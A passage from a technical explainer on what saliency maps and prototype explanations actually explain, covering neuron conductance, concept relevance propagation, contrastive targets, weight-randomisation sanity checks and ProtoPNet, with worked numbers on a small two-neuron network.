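Condᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dr.

The first factor in the integral is how the output responds to the neuron, and the second is how the neuron responds to the input. Summing over all inputs gives the neuron's total conductance. Captum calls the separate input scores "neuron conductance" and the neuron totals for a whole layer "layer conductance". These are the values for the small network, with a baseline of zero.

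| Neuron | Target | Scores for x1 and x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | logit of A | (4, −2) | 2 |
| h2 | logit of A | (2, 1) | 3 |
| h1 | logit of B | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| h2 | logit of B | (2, 1) | 3 |
| h1 | margin | (6, −3) | 3 |
| h2 | margin | (0, 0) | 0 |

The two rows for the logit of A add up to (6, −1), the integrated gradients of that logit, so conductance splits one map into a map for each neuron. All three maps through h1 have the same shape as h1's own gradient times input, (2, −1). The target changes only their size and sign because the output changes at a constant rate with h1 in this example. When that rate varies between the baseline and the input, the shape can change too.

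*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proves that a neuron's total conductance equals integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path that the layer's activations follow as the input moves from the baseline. We can therefore calculate the total by multiplying each small change in the neuron by the output's slope with respect to the neuron at that point and adding up the products, without computing the slopes from the inputs to the neuron. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024), which applies this method to models that rank search results, gives the intuition that if the output doesn't change over a stretch of the path, neurons that react there are not important to the decision.

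Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, summing the conductance of each filter's neurons. When they removed filters in order, starting with the highest conductance, the predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 removals. They calculated conductance for one logit, but a change of label depends on the difference between logits. A filter like h2, which supports the winner and the runner-up equally, would have high conductance but no effect on the label. The label changed after few removals, which suggests that such filters did not dominate the rankings.

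There is less evidence that integration improves the ranking. When filters were removed one at a time, the change in the logit correlated at 0.79 with conductance and at 0.92 with the simpler product of gradient and activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this test favours the simpler product because removing a single filter resembles a gradient. But when Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of a layer's neurons at once, in a network that reads handwritten digits, the two approaches had nearly equal errors, about 458 and 457 in the first layer.

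Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) routes a map through chosen neurons in a different way. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the value of an output and divides it among the nodes that produced it. If node i contributes zᵢⱼ to the total zⱼ that arrives at node j, it receives the share

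Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

In the small network, the 5 points of A's logit divide into 2 for h1 and 3 for h2. h1 then passes 4 points to x1 and −2 to x2, in proportion to their contributions of 2 and −1 to its value. CRP follows the same rule, but the user names one or more nodes in a layer, and the method sets the points of all the others in that layer to zero before continuing. If the user names h1, the map is (4, −2), the same as the conductance in the table. CRP and conductance agree here because the network is so simple, but in general they can differ.

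A CRP map therefore depends on both the output being explained and the internal filters that relevance is traced through, and changing either can reverse its signs. Achtibat and colleagues found four filters in a classifier that all reacted to buttons and keys. For a picture of a remote control, the two filters for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", and the filter for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a picture of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth filter had little effect on either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". A map of where these filters activate would not show any of these differences in relevance.

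In a user study, people judged from explanations whether a black border around a picture had influenced a classifier. With CRP, they correctly identified 89.1% of the cases in which it had and 72.6% of those in which it had not. With Grad-CAM the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, and with integrated gradients they were close to chance. Only the CRP explanations included example images of what each filter responds to, so we can't credit the improvement to the routing alone.

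### Neurons, positions and channels

Conductance and CRP do not specify how large the internal part should be. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about the image classifier GoogLeNet, represents the output of a convolutional layer as a cube. Two axes are the position in the image, and the third is the channel. A cell is a neuron, a column through all channels is a position, and a sheet through all positions is a channel.

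Different slices of the same layer give different information. For a picture of a Labrador retriever, a position slice can show that the area around the ear supported the class, but not whether the network used the ear's shape or its fur. A channel slice can show that a "floppy ear" detector contributed, but not where it fired. Single neurons preserve both kinds of information, but there are tens of thousands of them, too many for a person to look through. Grad-CAM produces a map of positions, so it doesn't show which channel was responsible. For the hidden layer of the small network, which has two channels and a single position, it returns 5 for the logit of A without showing how much of that came from h1.

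*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also groups neurons that tend to be active together, which reduces the cube to a handful of parts. These groups fit only one image, so they have to be recalculated for each new one. They also depend on what the grouping is meant to preserve. Under the earlier definitions, grouping by activation describes what the network detected, while grouping by attribution comes closer to giving the cause of its output.

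The slices can be the target of an attribution as well as its terms. The article calculates attributions between two hidden layers, for example from lower channels to a higher "floppy ear" channel. Such a map doesn't involve the classes. Neither does a map of a prototype's similarity score, even when it is overlaid on a photograph of a correctly classified bird.

### One logit or a contrast between classes

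Simonyan and colleagues preferred to explain a single logit rather than the probability because the logit isolates what the network uses as evidence for a class. A logit's map also stays the same if someone adds a class to the output layer without changing the existing weights. Some classifiers treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so they can label a scan with two diseases at once. In these classifiers, a class's logit alone determines its probability, so the explanation doesn't need to contrast it with other classes.

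Shrikumar and colleagues calculated contributions to logits to avoid saturation, then subtracted the average contribution across all classes. They reasoned that a neuron that contributes equally to every logit effectively contributes to no class. This correction makes the contribution of h2 zero.

This is also the main argument for explaining a contrast. A softmax depends only on differences between logits, so part of what a single logit's map shows may have no effect on the prediction. Wang and Wang point out that in a linear model, adding the same amount to one feature's weight for every class changes each class's explanation but no prediction. In the small network, raising both outgoing weights of h2 from 1 to 11 changes the logits to 35 and 32 but doesn't change the probabilities for any input. The gradient of A's logit changes from (3, −1) to (13, 9), so x2 now appears to support A,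 while the gradient of the margin is still (3, −3).

We could also replace the two outputs with a single output of 3h1 and convert it to a probability with a sigmoid, the one-output version of the softmax. The predictions would be identical, but the gradient of "the logit" would now be (3, −3). So whether a single-logit map is contrastive depends on how a programmer set up the output layer.

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish between the questions a user might ask. "Why husky?" is a pointwise question, and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" is a contrastive one. A question can also be about a group of classes rather than a single class, as in "Why dog?" Answers to different questions can conflict without either being wrong, since fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. To answer a contrastive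 question with Grad-CAM, they replace the logit in the formula with the difference between two logits and omit the final ReLU.

Their extension to groups can mislead if the scores are logits. To ask why a picture shows a sports car and not another car, they subtract the summed scores of the other cars from the score for "sports car". Their group has ten classes, so a feature that adds one point to all ten logits lowers the result by eight. The feature then seems to count heavily against "sports car", although it doesn't distinguish sports cars from any other car in the group. Subtracting the average of the other nine scores would fix this. Summing works with probabilities, because the sum is the probability that the network assigns to the other nine classes together.

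Experiments also support using the contrast between classes to answer questions about classification. In an example from Wang and Wang, a network shown a picture of a black-footed albatross gave that class a probability of 0.221 and northern fulmar 0.731. Blurring the areas that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against "albatross" should have raised the albatross probability, but it lowered it to 0.013. Blurring the areas marked by a contrastive version of Grad-CAM, which weights the competing classes as in the softmax derivation, raised it to 0.835.

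Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the pattern on a set of bird photographs in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. Counting only the top two classes, the second had an average probability of 0.288. Keeping the areas that supported it and blurring the rest raised this to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.759 with the contrastive version. In another test, on nine networks, they changed each pixel slightly in the direction that a gradient map indicated. Following maps of a single logit mainly raised that logit, while following contrastive maps raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy. Because both results follow from the targets' definitions, the test doesn't show that logit maps are faulty, only that they are poorly suited to questions about the predicted class.

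A contrast is also ambiguous until the user chooses what to compare with. Comparing with the strongest competitor leaves out all other classes. Comparing with the average of the other classes includes them, but Eriksson and colleagues found that this produced maps almost identical to those for a single logit. The softmax weights avoid an arbitrary choice, but they make the target change with each image. A named competitor is preferable when the reader already has a particular alternative in mind, as in Leino and colleagues' example of the sports car and the convertible.

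### The whole network as the target

The best argument for taking the whole network as a saliency map's target is that people affected by a classifier's decision usually want to know about the system rather than one of its nodes. A patient whose scan is classified as "malignant" has no reason to care how the programmers divided the output layer, and a map that covers only part of the computation may leave out what determined the classification.

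A single map can't cover everything the network computes. The predicted label doesn't work as a target because small changes to the input usually leave it unchanged, so its gradient is zero. The sum of the probabilities also has a gradient of zero, because it is always 1. One solution is to show a separate map for each likely class. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calculates the attribution from each position to all 1,000 classes, then compresses the result into colours. This shows where the network's evidence supports different classes, but the compression discards detail, and readers need help to understand the colours.

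If one number must be chosen, the probability of the predicted class is the closest substitute, since its formula includes every logit. But it may not depend on every weight. In the small network, the gradient map of A's logit doesn't depend on the two weights into B. The map of A's probability depends on those two weights but not on the two into h2, because h2 affects both logits equally.

We can check this by changing one weight. If the weight from x2 to h2 rises from 1 to 2, the gradient of A's logit changes from (3, −1) to (3, 0), while the gradient of A's probability stays at (0.136, −0.136). This check also exposes methods that return almost the same map for every target.

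## Testing the choice by randomising parts of the network

We can test a claimed target more generally by replacing whole groups of weights, rather than one, and recalculating the map. The map should change if we replace weights that the target depends on, and stay the same if we replace any others. Most published randomisation tests, which replace the weights with random numbers, check only whether the map changes when it should.

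### The procedure

1. State the target and the input, for example "the logit of A at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1".
2. Sort the weights into those that affect the target and those that don't. For the logit of A, six weights do and the two into B don't.
3. Calculate the map, randomise one group of weights, and calculate the map again for the same input and target. Fix the class by name, because a randomised network may predict a different class, and software that explains "the predicted class" would then switch targets.
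4. If the weights should matter, confirm that replacing them altered the target itself.
5. Measure how similar the two maps are, and repeat with other random numbers and other inputs.

The maps below are gradient maps of the small network, with simple replacement values so that the results are easy to check.

| Change to the network | Map of A's logit | Map of the margin | Map of h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
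| None | (3, −1) | (3, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Both weights into B set to 0 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Weight from x2 to h2 raised from 1 to 2 | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Weight from h1 to A raised from 2 to 5 | (6, −4) | (6, −6) | (1, −1) |
| Weight from x1 to h1 raised from 1 to 2 | (5, −1) | (6, −3) | (2, −1) |

When both weights into B are zero, B's logit is always zero, so the margin equals A's logit. The margin's map therefore changes from (3, −3) to (3, −1), while the map of A's logit stays at (3, −1). Each target has a different pattern of changes across the two tests. Changing the weight into h2 affects only the map of A's logit, changing the weights into B affects only the margin's map, and neither change affects the map of h1.

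We can use the same pattern to tell whether an unlabelled map from a real classifier explains a logit or a probability. With 1,000 classes, we randomise the weights into the 999 logits we are not explaining and run the tool once more. A map of the remaining logit must stay exactly the same, but a map of its probability should change.

Step 4 is necessary because changes to the weights can cancel. For example, if we double the weights into h1 and halve the weights out of it, the maps of both logits should stay the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses such changes in a separate test of gradients with respect to weights, not inputs. It checks whether decisions based on these gradients, such as which weights to remove, stay the same when the weights change but the function doesn't.

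The similarity measure can also hide a change. The maps (3, −3) and (3, −1) put the two inputs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, but their cosine similarity, which compares directions, is only 0.89. The second half of the test largely avoids this difficulty, because a map that doesn't depend on the replaced weights should match the original exactly, unless the method uses random samples.

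### The original sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Researchers had often judged saliency methods by how convincing their pictures looked. The team applied the test to Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and to two smaller kinds of network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes.

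They randomised weights in two ways. The cascading version starts at the output layer and works back towards the input, keeping each layer random as it moves to the next, which took 17 stages for Inception v3. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. They compared maps with four measures:

- rank correlation of the scores with their signs
- rank correlation of the scores without their signs
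- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness and pattern in small patches of two pictures
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each map.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed at any stage. Guided Backprop follows the ordinary gradient calculation but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map.

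The small network shows how Guided Backprop can miss a weight. For the logit of B, h1 receives −1 and h2 receives 1. Guided Backprop replaces the −1 with zero, so the map is (1, 1), whereas the true gradient is (0, 2). If we change the weight from h1 to B from −1 to −50, the gradient becomes (−49, 51), but the Guided Backprop map is still (1, 1). The map therefore can't be a complete account of the logit of B, which depends on that weight.

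For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But measures that ignore sign stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several more stages. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to multiplying by the input. If we multiply a picture by random numbers, its dark areas still get scores near zero and its shapes remain visible.

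A method that fails this test can pass it with a different choice of target. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the labels compete by using the gradients of all the logits instead of only the chosen one. With this change, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights, then trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided Backprop still assigned positive scores to most of a digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels. The researchers compare such methods to edge detectors, which find outlines in a picture without using a model.

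### Why some maps ignore the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the original code that had kept the Guided Backprop maps identical even when early layers were random. The main result still held in their own runs, where the Guided Backprop map didn't change when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. Several other methods that replace the gradient with another rule also failed the test, including common versions of LRP.

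They proved why for one group of these methods, those that use the *z⁺ rule*. This rule divides each node's relevance only among the nodes that contributed positively to it. Suppose every layer has two nodes, and each node passes 0.6 of its relevance to the node directly below and 0.4 to the other one. We can start with all the relevance on the first class or all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Starting from class 1 | Starting from class 2 |
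|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

The difference shrinks by a factor of five at each layer, so in a deep network the two classes get almost the same map.

1. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix, and the whole backward pass is the product of these matrices.
2. Under the z⁺ rule, no entry in any of the matrices is negative. Each column of the product is therefore a mixture, with non-negative weights, of the columns of the matrix nearest the input, so it lies between them.
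3. Each further matrix mixes the columns again and brings them closer together, until all of them point in almost the same direction, c. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one, and we can write it as cγᵀ.
4. Multiplying this matrix by any starting vector v gives c × (γᵀv), which is c times a single number. The last layers determine only that number, and rescaling the map for display removes it, except perhaps for its sign.

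Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If each node passes 1.4 times its relevance straight down and −0.4 times across, the shares still add up to 1, but after one layer the two starting points move apart from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 1.4). The proof also excludes some special cases, such as matrices whose columns stay at right angles. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than dense ones because each filter mixes only nearby positions.

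Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 images per network. They started the backward pass from two random vectors and computed the cosine similarity between the results. On a network of only six layers, the median similarity under the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999. They also compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

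The second comparison is especially useful for identifying a target because it keeps the network fixed and changes only the logit we explain. If the map for "Persian cat" is the same as the map for "King Charles spaniel", it isn't specific to either class.

This problem doesn't affect gradient maps, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, or methods such as LIME that use only inputs and outputs. The proportional rule described earlier for Concept Relevance Propagation also avoids it because it keeps negative contributions. In a ReLU network without constant terms, that rule gives the same result as gradient times input. DeepLIFT, which works with differences from a reference input, was the only modified rule to pass. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, it converged like the others. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency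 maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a similar division for images, where every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation.

Some popular combinations of LRP rules are harder to judge. One uses the proportional rule for the final dense layers and a converging rule for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, its maps change when the last layers are randomised, but Sixt and colleagues found that the change mostly brightens or darkens whole regions and leaves the fine detail the same. The class can therefore explain which region is bright but not the outlines inside it.

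*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues instead that these maps represent the input information the network used in its decision, not how much each input mattered. Even if this is right, "importance of each pixel to the class" is the wrong label for them.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail the randomisation test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map of the trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond most strongly to the digit, and then the two maps look alike whatever method produced them.

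They therefore designed tasks for which a trained and an untrained network should respond to different parts of a picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network reached an accuracy of about 0.77 on these pairs. Its Guided Backprop and plain gradient maps both highlighted the espresso, while the maps of an untrained network covered both photographs.

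The evidence is mainly example pictures, but it shows that Guided Backprop responds to training. It doesn't contradict the results on the last layers. The untrained network had random weights in every layer, so even a map that depends only on the early layers would differ between the trained and untrained networks. To find out whether the last layers also affect the map, we would have to randomise them alone and use images that contain more than one object.

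In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) begin by blurring the regions that each saliency map scored highest and measuring how far the class's probability fell, using 1,000 photographs and three networks. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients and integrated gradients. Randomisation tests rank these two groups in the opposite order. Five of the six researchers helped to invent LRP, so they have a stake in the result, but their two main arguments don't depend on it.

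The first concerns noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor tiny. A map made of random numbers would therefore get an excellent score, and gradient maps benefit because gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise.

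The second argument is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If no node in the early layers responds to a pixel, nothing built on those layers can either, so a correct map must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of nodes has activations at least ten times as large as another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that random weights give the weaker group an equal or larger positive contribution is at most about 3%.

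Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a network with such connections, many logits stayed close to their old values and the LRP map barely changed, as it should have. Step 4 of the procedure is meant to catch this case.

Binder and colleagues don't reject the idea that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanation. They conclude that the test can be used to check whether randomisation has an effect, but not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it doesn't undermine the rank-one argument. Surviving structure in the early layers explains why maps for two classes should be similar, but not why they should be nearly identical when other methods find clear differences. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test isn't decisive either,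 because it relies on unnatural images and its result depends on how the images are altered.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their Smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and it randomises layers from the input upwards so that trained early layers can't preserve the old pattern. The averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient methods, as the noise argument predicts. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for a small part of the differences.

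Their Efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and calculates the entropy ξ, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. The result is

(ξ after full randomisation − ξ before) / ξ before,

and a positive value counts in the method's favour. This avoids SSIM's preference for noise, but it is less useful for finding a target. It randomises every layer at once, so it can't separate the logit of A from h1. It also ignores where the scores are, so a map whose bright area moved from the bird to the background could get the same entropy as before.

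### Current practice

Researchers still use the test in 2026, but with no common protocol. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises layers from the top down and reports similarity after randomising every layer. It leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map with every sign reversed counts as unchanged. Neither design shows which layer a map depends on.

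*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) is more informative here because it randomises only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16. The maps from SplitLRP, a relevance method, hardly changed, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper cites the objections to top-down tests and treats the result as one diagnostic among several. Binder and colleagues explain why some similarity is expected, but a rank correlation this high is strong evidence that SplitLRP's maps carry little information about those three layers.

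Results can still depend on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer for medical images that produces its own explanation map. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, which suggests that it fails the test, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative scores, because such maps point in roughly the same direction. For example, (3, 2) and (2, 3) rank their inputs in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.92.

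Both sides accept that an explanation should depend on the model it explains, so their dispute is mostly about measurement. The 2026 papers use randomisation as one check among others.

### What a result says about the target

If a map doesn't change after a replacement that clearly altered the claimed target, this counts against the claim but doesn't make the map useless. A correct map of h1 would fail every test that randomises only the output layer, because h1 comes earlier. Sixt and colleagues give the example of a map that reflects only local, low-level features, which may be good enough for finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan if those features predict the disease and the scan contains no conflicting evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that researchers did not state.

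A change in the map is weaker evidence, because several targets can share the same weights. The map of the margin changes when we replace the weights into h1, but so would a map of the logit of A or of the whole network. In the second half of the test, we replace the weights into h2, and the margin's map stays at (3, −3). This rules out the logit of A and shows that "the whole network" was too broad. The second half also catches random-noise maps, which pass any test that requires a change but fail one that requires the map to stay the same.

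Passing both halves doesn't prove that the target is as small as possible. We may have tested too few groups of weights, or the way we compared the maps may have hidden the difference. For example, raising the weight from h1 to A from 2 to 5 changes the margin's map from (3, −3) to (6, −6). Anyone who rescales both maps before comparing them will see no difference, and could wrongly conclude that the map is about h1 alone.

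## Which part of a prototype network an explanation is about

A prototype network explains a classification by pointing to particular prototypes, which it also uses to calculate that classification. But "prototype" can mean a vector in latent space, the node that compares image patches with that vector, or the training photograph shown to the user, so pointing to a prototype doesn't by itself identify which component the explanation is about. A change to the encoder can alter what the node computes without changing the vector or the photograph.

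### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet, a bird classifier. Its encoder produces a patch vector z at each of the 49 grid positions. For each prototype p, a similarity unit reduces these vectors to a single score in three steps.

1. The unit calculates the squared distance ‖z − p‖² to every patch vector.
2. It turns each squared distance into a similarity, log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Distant patches score close to 0. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2.
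3. It keeps only the highest of its 49 scores, so two matching wings score no higher than one.

In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against one prototype of that species and its wing scored 4.392 against another.

Training has three stages. The first trains the encoder and the prototypes together. It keeps the class weights, which combine the scores into logits, fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The loss in this stage penalises wrong answers, images with no patch close to a prototype of their own class, and patches close to prototypes of other classes. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class. The third stage retrains only the class weights and pushes those between a prototype and other classes towards zero.

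Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the top two logits are at least 2m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) apart, where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the movement. With ten prototypes per class, the required gap is at least about 13.9, even when the prototypes hardly move. The theorem therefore covers only very confident predictions, and for the rest we have to measure accuracy again after projection.

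To display a prototype, the software runs its training photograph through the network and enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph. It then crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. It does the same with the new photograph and shows the two crops side by side.

An earlier network, built by Oscar Li and colleagues in 2018, had prototypes that stood for whole images. It used a decoder, a network that turns latent vectors back into images, to draw each prototype. According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. A decoded picture also depends on the decoder's weights, which the network doesn't use to classify a new image, so a poor picture may come from a flaw in the decoder rather than in the prototype. ProtoPNet avoids this problem because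 each of its prototypes is exactly the encoding of a real image patch.

### Two prototypes by hand

We can turn the small network into a prototype network by keeping its two hidden nodes as the encoder and replacing its output layer. The input x1 = 2, x2 = 1 still has the latent vector (1, 3). Class A's prototype is (1, 2), the encoding of a training input (1.5, 0.5). Class B's is (3, 3), the encoding of (3, 0). The class weights are 1 and −0.5, and ε is small enough to ignore. There is only one position, so step 3 involves no choice.

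| | Prototype of A | Prototype of B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Squared distance from (1, 3) | 1 | 4 |
| Similarity | log 2 ≈ 0.693 | log 1.25 ≈ 0.223 |
| Contribution to the logit of A | 0.693 | −0.112 |
| Contribution to the logit of B | −0.347 | 0.223 |
| Contribution to the margin | 1.040 | −0.335 |

The logits are about 0.58 for A and −0.12 for B, so the network predicts A. If we set the similarity to A's prototype to zero, A's margin over B falls to −0.335 and the prediction changes to B. Setting the other similarity to zero increases the margin.

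### Five candidates

The explanation "this looks like the prototype of A" could be about any of five parts of the network. The last column shows how many of the network's 12 learned numbers each part involves.

| Candidate | Output in the example | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype vector | none | 2 |
| Similarity unit, starting from the latent vector | 0.693 | 2 |
| Similarity unit with the encoder | 0.693 | 6 |
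| Its weighted contribution to the logit of A, with the encoder | 0.693 | 7 |
| Whole prototype layer with the encoder | 0.693 and 0.223 | 8 |

The vector alone computes nothing, so it isn't a component in the sense used here, even though training adjusts it, projection moves it, and most papers call it "the prototype". Its individual numbers are also arbitrary. A quarter turn of the latent space, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a), moves the latent vector to (−3, 1) and the prototypes to (−2, 1) and (−3, 3). The squared distances are still 1 and 4, and the distances for every other input are unchanged too, so no prediction changes. The encoder of Chen and colleagues ends in a function that keeps its outputs between 0 and 1, which rules out many rotations, but we can always reorder the channels of the encoder and the prototypes together without changing any prediction.

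The similarity unit is the smallest candidate that computes a function. It is the right target for a claim about latent space, such as "this patch vector is at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype", but people who use a bird classifier see photographs rather than patch vectors.

For them, the encoder has to be part of the component. Suppose the encoder swaps its two outputs, so that our input becomes (3, 1), while the prototypes and class weights stay the same. The squared distances are now 5 and 4, the similarities are about 0.182 and 0.223, and the logits are about 0.07 for A and 0.13 for B. The network now predicts B, although only the encoder has changed. The training input for A is now encoded as (2, 1), so a display that still showed it next to the prototype (1, 2) would be wrong. Projecting the prototypes again moves A's to (2, 1), leaves B's at (3, 3), and restores the original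 logits. The prediction depends on where the encoder places images relative to the prototypes, and that depends on both the encoder and the prototype vectors.

The word "because" fits the weighted contribution better than the similarity alone. A patch can closely resemble a prototype whose weight for a class is zero, so the resemblance has no effect on that class. The same similarity can also count for one class and against another, as similarity to A's prototype does here.

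The argument for explaining the whole prototype layer is that the network predicts by comparing an input's similarities to different prototypes. A similarity of 0.693 to A's prototype leads to the answer A only if the similarity to B's prototype is lower. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decisions rest only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are facts about the prototype layer and the class weights, but the third depends on the encoder, which is as hard to interpret as any other deep network.

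Later designs also help choose between the candidates. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) examines ProtoTree, which passes its similarity scores to a decision tree and so has no weighted contributions to logits. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) includes PIPNet, which has no prototype vectors because it treats each channel of the encoder's output as a map of similarity scores. Both networks still have a part that takes in a photograph and returns one similarity score. The similarity unit with its encoder is therefore the best default target for "this looks like that". A claim about why the bird received its label must also include the class weights.

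The training patch isn't on the list because it is data. We could delete every training photograph after projection and the network would make the same predictions. More than one photograph can fit the same vector. In the small network, the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 2) both have the encoding (0, 2), so either could illustrate a prototype at that point. The patch is one of the terms of the explanation, used as evidence of what the similarity unit responds to.

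### Similar to the network, similar to a person

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand ProtoPNet's explanations only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person sees them as similar. They tested whether each kind of similarity implies the other.

For the first test, they took a correctly classified image of a bird and a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels, at most 8/255 of the brightness range, that would lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. They tried this with the five most similar prototypes on 200 images per network, and counted an image as a success if at least one prototype moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34.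 In their examples, the species prediction stayed correct and people couldn't see the change.

The noise did not change the prototypes or class weights, so the explanation moved only because the encoder's output changed. It was still accurate about the similarity unit, whose highest score was on the stomach. But a reader would be wrong to infer that the network had found something that looks like a head. This test is weak evidence about ordinary photographs, because adversarial noise is a known weakness of neural networks and one prototype out of five is a lenient standard for success.

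The second test is closer to what happens in practice, where photographs from different sources may be compressed differently. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species with JPEG at 20% quality. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2% on test images with the same pattern of compression and 44.8% on the original test images. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both test sets, so the whole drop came from the first 100, where accuracy must have fallen by about 70 percentage points. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, but its explanations still showed pairs of similar-looking bird parts.

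Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the first test to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. Compressing random training images from every species made the similarity scores less erratic without such a large loss of accuracy. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 74.7% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one.

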